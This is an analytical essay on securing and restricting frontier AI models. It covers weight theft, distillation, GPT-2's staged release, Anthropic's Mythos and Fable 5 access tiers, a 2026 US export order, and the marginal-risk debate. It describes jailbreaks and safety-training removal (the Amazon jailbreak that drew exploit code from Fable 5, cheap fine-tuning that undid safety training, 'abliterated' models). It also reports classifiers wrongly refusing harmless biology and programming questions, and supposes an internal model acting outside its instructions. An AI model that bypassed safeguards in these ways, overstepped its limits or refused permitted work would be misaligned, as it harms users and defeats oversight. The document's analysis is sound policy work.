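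Companies also choose which breaches to disclose. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public, who learned of it from The New York Times more than a year later.

Anthropic had several reasons to publish its figures. It wanted Congress to tighten controls on chips and to make it easier for AI companies to share information about attacks, because it believes antitrust law discourages such sharing. It was also preparing to go public. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba affair could make the company look strategically important, but thought investors would worry more about its future profits. That worry might have been a reason not to publish.

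The incidents can show that a route works and roughly how long some losses went unnoticed, but not how often theft happens or which route is most common. Distillation probably looks especially frequent because every exchange passes through the victim's servers, where the company can count it, while someone who leaves with a memorized design creates no log entry.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal a developer's model weights. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

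| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Approximate resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
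| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5, and RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 soon without government help. Ding's copying falls under level 3 because he was an insider. The levels do not cover distillation because it does not involve taking the weights.

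Developers' claims fall well short of the top level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for governments. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically from the attackers it aimed to stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers directly to RAND's scale and recommends higher levels as models become more capable. The framework doesn't show that the company has reached those levels, and the public evidence for both companies' security is mostly their own descriptions.

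Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology for securing weights and protecting secret algorithms as "medium" in readiness, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. They work for MIRI and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard security is.

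Attackers may also improve. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood argued that Chinese methods of taking American AI tend to escalate and could eventually involve substantial support from the state's security services. That would move a company's likely opponent from level 3 to level 4 or 5, regardless of what the company did.

### What security costs

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. If 1,000 employees can copy a model, a spy has 1,000 people to bribe or deceive. If only 20 can copy it and each needs a colleague's approval, the spy has to bribe or deceive at least two of those 20.

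The others must then wait for permission or use an interface that runs the model without revealing the file. If 100 researchers each needed approval twice a week and waited two hours each time, they would spend 400 hours a week waiting, as much time as ten full-time staff work. The real loss would be smaller if they had other work to do, and larger if delays left expensive chips idle. Researchers who study what happens inside a model would be affected most, because their experiments need direct access to the weights.

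Dividing knowledge between teams causes a less visible loss. In wartime Germany, boron in the graphite spoiled one physicist's measurement. Another physicist found the boron, but the two were apparently never in direct contact. An AI company that forbids its teams to discuss their methods may likewise make the same mistake twice, and outsiders will never hear about it.

A second defence is to limit how much data can leave the network. A 10-megabit-per-second connection would take weeks to carry Kimi K3's weights but could still deliver about 300 four-kilobyte answers a second. A large commercial service would need a higher limit, which would also let a thief copy the weights out faster.

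This slows research when engineers have to move a new version of a model to another data centre or give a copy to a partner. The company can allow exceptions, but each one is a way the weights could get out.

Hardware can also keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run the model, so an administrator who copies the computer's storage gets a file that is useless without the key. This protects a model in a rented data centre better than a contract would, although the company must guard the keys just as carefully.

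Hardware protection hinders research more than it hinders serving customers. A finished model performs much the same operations all day, so engineers can adapt the system once. Researchers change their programs constantly, and when a training run fails they want to look at the data that the hardware hides. Older chips may also lack the protection, in which case the company has to replace them or do without it. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of a more ambitious version, in which a model could run only on particular hardware, as "low", meaning that it has no working prototype.

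Outsiders can't measure how much these defences slow research, because companies don't publish how long their researchers wait or which experiments they abandon. Better figures exist for defences against distillation, since those affect customers. EconoTimes reports early results showing that Anthropic's new safeguards cut both the data distillers could collect and the reasoning they extracted by 90% to 99%. But some customers had to change their software, and the safeguards could wrongly block up to one harmless request in a thousand.

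At that rate, a hospital or small software company that sends a million harmless requests would have up to 1,000 refused. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Stricter identity checks would stop more fake accounts, but Anthropic found that copiers most often exploited the accounts it offers to educational users, security researchers and start-ups. Tightening checks on those accounts would therefore burden some of the people hosted access is supposed to serve.

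## AI models and findings withheld since 2019

Stricter security only protects a model that its developer has already decided to withhold. Developers have announced such decisions a few times since 2019, citing safety. OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-documented early case, and enough time has passed to see how delaying its release turned out.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It published the research paper but released only the smallest version of the model, because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that releasing the larger versions in stages left time to analyse the risks and benefits as model size increased.

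| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey of how believable people found the model's writing. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. That small difference also suggests that the August release had already created most of whatever risk convincing text posed.

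Outside researchers used the delay to study misuse. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI itself built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text. It had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 95%, a detector misses about 50,000 of every million generated articles, compared with 100 to 1,000 at the accuracy OpenAI estimated was necessary.

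By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 without OpenAI's weights, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and OpenAI concluded that coordination among developers was "difficult, but possible."

Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, then rebuilt the full-size model and published its weights more than two months before OpenAI did. Google supplied the computing, which *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values at about $50,000. Like OpenAI, the students collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, but they worked out their own way to clean the text because OpenAI had explained little about its method. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test collections.

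They took much of their code and many of their settings from Grover, a fake news generator. Grover's developers had withheld the weights of its largest versions, but the method was still available to anyone.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that many others could also replicate GPT-2, and that models like it were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. As in the unilateralist's curse, once one team disagreed with withholding the model and released its copy, it no longer mattered how many earlier groups had kept theirs private. It is hard to say that this team was wrong, since OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anybody had misused GPT-2 when it released the full version in November.

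OpenAI admitted it could not know about every threat. But when the full model came out, the smaller versions had been public for two to nine months, and the largest of them was nearly as convincing. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm. OpenAI suggested that misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably, so we can infer little from this about stronger models. Other organisations had released larger models since August, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

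A staged release also fails if the weights leak between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Mythos Preview and the forecast of a lead

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

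Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and combine them. In the Linux kernel, for example, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in Firefox.

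Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic published a 244-page model card for everyone else. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published without selling the model. Anthropic withheld the weights and most access to the model but publicised the finding that an AI system could do these things. Publicising it warned defenders and also showed competitors that the goal was attainable.

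Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models with abilities similar to Mythos's in six to 18 months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of six to 12 months for "many other AI companies."

The nearest competitor took much less time. Axios reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a large jump in hacking ability for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month. Anthropic's own researchers reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by late September, slightly sooner than the earliest date in Graham's forecast. Two models that can both build exploits are not necessarily equal overall,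 but an attacker may need only that ability.

### How many flaws anyone fixed

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. The count of repairs closest to that release dates from 22 May.

By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 remained unfixed at the public release.

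Better figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 of them, and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard figures quoted in Openwall (2026). That is 6% of the disclosed flaws and 0.4% of all those flagged. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 disclosed flaws that Anthropic considered serious.

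Anthropic gave several reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Reports also had to wait for a human assessment, except for 1,129 that Anthropic had passed on unchecked at maintainers' request. Of the first 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious, reviewers judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious.

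Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it probably understates how long patching takes.

A comparison with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available Anthropic model, suggests that the model did not limit the repairs. Companies used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They could act quickly because they did not need outside volunteers to accept the changes.

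The repairs continued after the public release. By 2 November, the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Since 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an average of 21 flaws a day and maintainers had patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog is smaller because Anthropic misses some repairs and some reports are mistaken.

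How much a head start protects defenders depends heavily on how fast they deploy their fixes, and nine weeks was far too short for open-source software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Those that joined straight away had a week before the public gained access to a related model with safeguards, and they could still use Mythos Preview after that.

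### Publishing proof of a secret

On the day of the launch, Anthropic explained a few flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others that it could not yet describe, it published a cryptographic hash because it wanted credit for finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account that the Glasswing announcement refers to.

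A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the document. The procedure has two steps:

1. Before the repair, publish c = H(d), where d is the description of the flaw and H is the hash function.
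2. After the repair, publish d. Anyone can then calculate H(d) and check that it equals c.

If the description is very short, an attacker could guess likely sentences and hash each one until the hashes match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to d before hashing it, and reveal both later.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact description by 7 April, but not that the flaw was serious. Until Anthropic publishes the description, readers cannot tell whether the flaw was real. The hash also does not show how many other findings turned out to be wrong. Hashes therefore establish priority, which worried Joliot's group in 1939, but they do not help a legislator decide in April whether the restriction is justified.

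Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) said that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data looked "fishy," and that Anthropic expected readers to trust it without seeing the details.

Details that came out later gave the sceptics some support. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws. It listed 202 fixed findings, while the company's dashboard showed 421, and it listed another 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the count. He thinks AI tools are very useful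 for finding flaws, but criticises Anthropic's claims and records.

### Whether other models could find the same flaws

Restricting Mythos Preview would have achieved little if attackers could have found the same flaws with an ordinary model. Other people did find some of the flaws without it. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

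This does not show that a small open model could have replaced Mythos Preview. A flaw is easier to find when someone shows the model the faulty lines than when the model has to search a thousand projects. A model that flags every function as suspicious will catch every flaw, but it will also raise a huge number of false alarms. Even Mythos Preview raised five alarms in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed only one as a vulnerability. A fair comparison would give each model the whole program and the same budget, and count false alarms as well as flaws found.

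Anthropic itself said in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were less effective at exploiting flaws. This is consistent with the July tests of Kimi K3, which made partial progress on known flaws but never completed an exploit. In the spring, open models were therefore probably an adequate substitute for someone looking for simple flaws, but not for someone who wanted complete attacks.

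The overlap is also a reason to report flaws quickly. While Anthropic waits for reviewers to check a finding, an attacker may discover the same flaw before the maintainer knows about it.

### One model with two levels of access

On 22 May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a Mythos-class model, and on 2 June it repeated that such safeguards did not yet exist. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards must have been nearly ready when it made the earlier statements.

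Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to users who already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5's system passes risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, and some requests that look like distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models, withholding methods as well as hacking skills.

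Small AI systems called classifiers select which requests to divert. Anthropic set them to stop obviously harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and many that were probably harmless. Because this range is wide, a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round the safeguards, may unlock only the harmless requests at its edge. But programmers and biologists also have legitimate questions refused or answered by a weaker model. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

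OpenAI chose a similar division in September 2026, when it made GPT-6 Astra generally available but reserved its strongest hacking functions for a few users. It had already limited unrestricted use of its hacking-capable models to vetted researchers, companies and government partners. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single restricted programme with three access tiers that security professionals can apply for.

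Neither company has set a date for giving everyone these functions. Mythos Preview began as a temporary head start, but the restriction now looks more like a permanent licensing system run by the companies. This system can include many more defenders than the original list of 50, as long as the companies can tell defenders from attackers.

### Safety or scarce computing power

Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview because it was expensive to run. After the initial free credits, partners pay $125 per million output tokens, more than eight times the price of Kimi K3. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July after a suspension, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic would have had less reason to set this limit if it had plenty of spare chips.

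In April, safety and cost would have led to the same decision. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the company may have given up less than the announcement implied. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain operating systems, banks and networks, or why it offered them up to $100 million in free use when it could have sold the same capacity to the highest bidders.

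The June release is a clearer test of whether cost explains the restricted access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so an answer from either should cost about the same. Yet anyone could buy Fable 5, while only a small vetted group could use Mythos 5. Concern about hacking, unlike cost, can explain that difference. Computing power may well have affected the timing in April, but only Anthropic's internal records could show how much.

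### Published proofs from an unreleased model

OpenAI has published mathematical proofs from a model that it has not released. Anthropic did the reverse with Mythos Preview, letting partners use the model but keeping secret most of the software flaws it found.

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, and a computer can check each step if the proof is in a suitable formal language. This avoids much of the problem Arrow described, because readers can judge the finding for themselves. A proof also rarely helps anyone do harm. Cryptography is an exception, since a fast way to factor large numbers would break codes people use every day.

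Readers still cannot tell from the proofs how often the model failed, what the successes cost, or how it would do on problems that outsiders chose. Competitors learn that such results are possible but must work out for themselves how to achieve them. For mathematics, publishing the proofs while withholding the model seems reasonable if the developer thinks the model has other, more dangerous abilities, though it means outside mathematicians cannot use the model for their own work.

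Keeping a model internal also leaves the risks of internal use. Employees can misuse it, and intruders can steal it. A model that acts outside its instructions can do damage on the company's own network before any customer has seen it. Tests of hacking ability are especially difficult to run safely because the model needs something to attack, and a mistake in isolating the test network could let it reach real machines. Outsiders will have less chance to notice any of these risks if the model is not sold.

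### The export rule that exempted published weights

Governments have also tried to control who can obtain AI models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold only the largest training runs would reach.

The rule exempted weights that their developer had published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. This is sensible, because requiring a licence achieves little if foreigners can download a better model. But a company could also escape the rule by publishing its weights, which is irreversible.

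In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The controls on weights never had time to operate, so they provide no evidence about whether such controls work.

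### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

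The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one this broadly, and weapons of mass destruction are an awkward reason to restrict a model that finds software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

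The order also appears to treat using a hosted model as an export. Kevin Wolf, the former export official, has said that sending questions to a model is not an export. Outsiders don't have the order's text, so they can't tell how the department dealt with this difficulty.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic names in its test of the exploit could also write the code, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

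If this is right, the order delayed hardly any attackers, since they could have used one of the other models. But the evidence comes from the company whose product was offline, and its interests had changed. In April it wanted people to recognise how exceptional its new model was, but in June it needed to show that what the model had revealed was ordinary. Both claims can be true, because the Amazon report concerned simple flaws. The government may also have worried that someone who got round the safeguards once would find a way to reach more dangerous abilities, but it did not publish its reasoning.

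Defenders that had just received Mythos 5 also lost access to it for two weeks or more, though the order left Anthropic's other models available, presumably including Mythos Preview. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's letter, which said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export," the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

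Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after going offline. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users who complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If the government had applied the first criterion on 12 June, it would have tested the other models before restricting this one.

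Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security said the Commerce Department could end this speculation by explaining what threat it was addressing. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce."

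OpenAI soon faced a restriction too, which makes it less likely that the dispute was only about Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this limited preview as mandatory. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

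## The arguments for and against restricting release

The order against Fable 5 concerned one company's models, but in July 2026, according to press reports, some US officials were considering a much wider restriction that would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with most of the older arguments about openness, and its response showed which ones were still in dispute.

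### The July 2026 exchange

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later. Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply by Amodei on 27 July.

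| Question | The open letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Can a developer control weights after publishing them? | No | No |
| Does broad access favour defenders? | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and openness lets many teams find flaws | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| What should protect the public? | Testing, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
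| What about distillation? | Targeted action against unlawful extraction | Targeted action against industrial-scale copying |

They agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also rejected the ban on practical grounds, because anyone who would use a model for an attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

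The letter says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, which is more cautious than Amodei's summary that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But the disagreement over testing is real. Protections tied to demonstrated harm suit a product that its maker can change later, whereas the harm from published weights may appear only after it is too late to withhold them. Amodei's alternative is also difficult, as he acknowledges, because the tests would have to be global and China would have to take part.

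### Marginal risk

Both sides compare open models with closed ones, because a danger that exists either way is no reason to treat open models differently. This is the idea behind marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates compared with what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness this way.

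Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a test with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
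5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six may have been correct, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger to society.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed some marginal risks themselves. They rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They rated the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent as considerable. The rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. It dates from early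 2024, long before open models could write working exploits, so it is a poor guide to the risk from current open models.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by an agency of the US Commerce Department, used a stricter definition. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met all three of these conditions:

- It is greater for models with published weights than for similar closed models.
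- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how quickly open models match closed ones, and prepare to act. NTIA also recognised that if the government waits for evidence, proof that a model was too dangerous to publish may come after its publication, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released.

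Small increases in marginal risk can also add up, as critics of OpenAI's gpt-oss decision pointed out. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten releases, the danger could reach about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10) without anyone breaking the rule.

A release's measured marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already on offer. In the example, the tenth release adds 10% to risk against the post-AI baseline, but the total increase is 159% against a baseline fixed before the first release. The paper finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

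Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one careless developer could cause many others to lower their standards at once. A company may also misjudge what its competitor's model can do. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the damage even if it is no more capable than the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open releases, calling them a "slippery slope."

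Marginal risk is still useful despite this objection. If an equally dangerous model is already public, a developer that withholds its own prevents little harm, and marginal risk correctly measures this. But a government that can set rules for every developer also needs to know the total risk. NTIA itself wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

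### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for restricting release because developers lose control of what they publish. Developers will sometimes misjudge how dangerous a model is, and they can correct the mistake if they host the model but not once people have downloaded it. Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable systems. Their premises more clearly support the weaker conclusion that publishing weights requires stronger evidence of safety than selling access does.

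Supporters of restricting release add that a safety test covers only the version the developer tested. Researchers removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for under $200, and anyone can share a model they have altered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests, finds more than 8,000 models.

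Monitoring has also caught misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably not have seen what they were doing.

The value of keeping control depends on what a developer would learn by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings benefits worth 10, and a 10% chance of causing harm worth 50. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. Waiting a year would lose 2 of the 10 units of benefit but give the developer a chance, r, of discovering the danger if there is one. The expected value of waiting is:

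0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 50 = 2.2 + 5r

Waiting is better if r is above 36%. If the developer learns nothing during the year, the delay loses 1.8 units. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model in the meantime.

The industry letter concedes the loss of control but argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. Toh and Jain answer that a company can detect such an attack on a hosted model and cut off the attacker. This is a real advantage only when the company notices the attack.

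Developers and governments also lose less control when the published weights belong to a very large model. NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands can have some effect. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones they run and could help developers monitor them. A model that needs 64 specialised chips is therefore easier to police than one that fits on a laptop. The argument that release cannot be undone is strongest for small models with one very dangerous skill.

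### Attackers with and without another route

States and large criminal groups can steal a model or find a substitute. Unskilled people usually can't, and there are many more of them. If most of those who might misuse a dangerous model depend on somebody publishing it, withholding it keeps it from most of them, even if a few determined groups still get it. NTIA considers a version of this argument as it applies to weapons.

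The best evidence for restricting release comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people used open models to make huge numbers of sexual images without consent, including images of specific people. This was already possible with Photoshop, but open models adapted for the purpose made it much easier for people with little skill. Many of the models could run on a phone or a laptop, so it was too late to contain them. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the adapted versions and the distribution of the images.

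NTIA notes that an unskilled person with a model's help would still need expertise and laboratory equipment to produce a pathogen for a biological weapon. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet. Those studies tested much weaker models, so they do not show how much current models add. This argument is also less convincing for hacking, since an attacker can carry out the whole attack from a computer.

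Gomes makes the main argument against restriction, which is that determined groups will get round it through channels that are harder to observe. A restriction with no supervised alternative may therefore reduce what authorities can see more than it reduces the risk. As evidence, Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, a capable open model from a company subject to export controls on chips, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

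Both examples concern controls on chips, so they are only indirect evidence about withholding weights. The smuggling shows that people evaded the controls, but also that chips were hard enough to get that people would pay smugglers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give a closer comparison in *Beyond the Binary*. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, yet DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. This suggests that a substitute was available, but general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons. Özcan and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's exact tests and thresholds were secret.

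These two arguments are compatible because they concern different people. In Commey's welfare model, a restriction that fails to stop states can still be worthwhile if the opportunistic misuse it prevents outweighs the burden on everyone else.

### Whether broad access favours defenders

The argument for a defender-first window, such as the one Anthropic created for Mythos Preview, is that it lets defenders repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The letter's signatories would reply that excluded defenders face the same attackers with weaker tools. The slow pace of open-source repairs supports both sides, since it suggests that maintainers need more time and that a few weeks of exclusive access will not give them enough.

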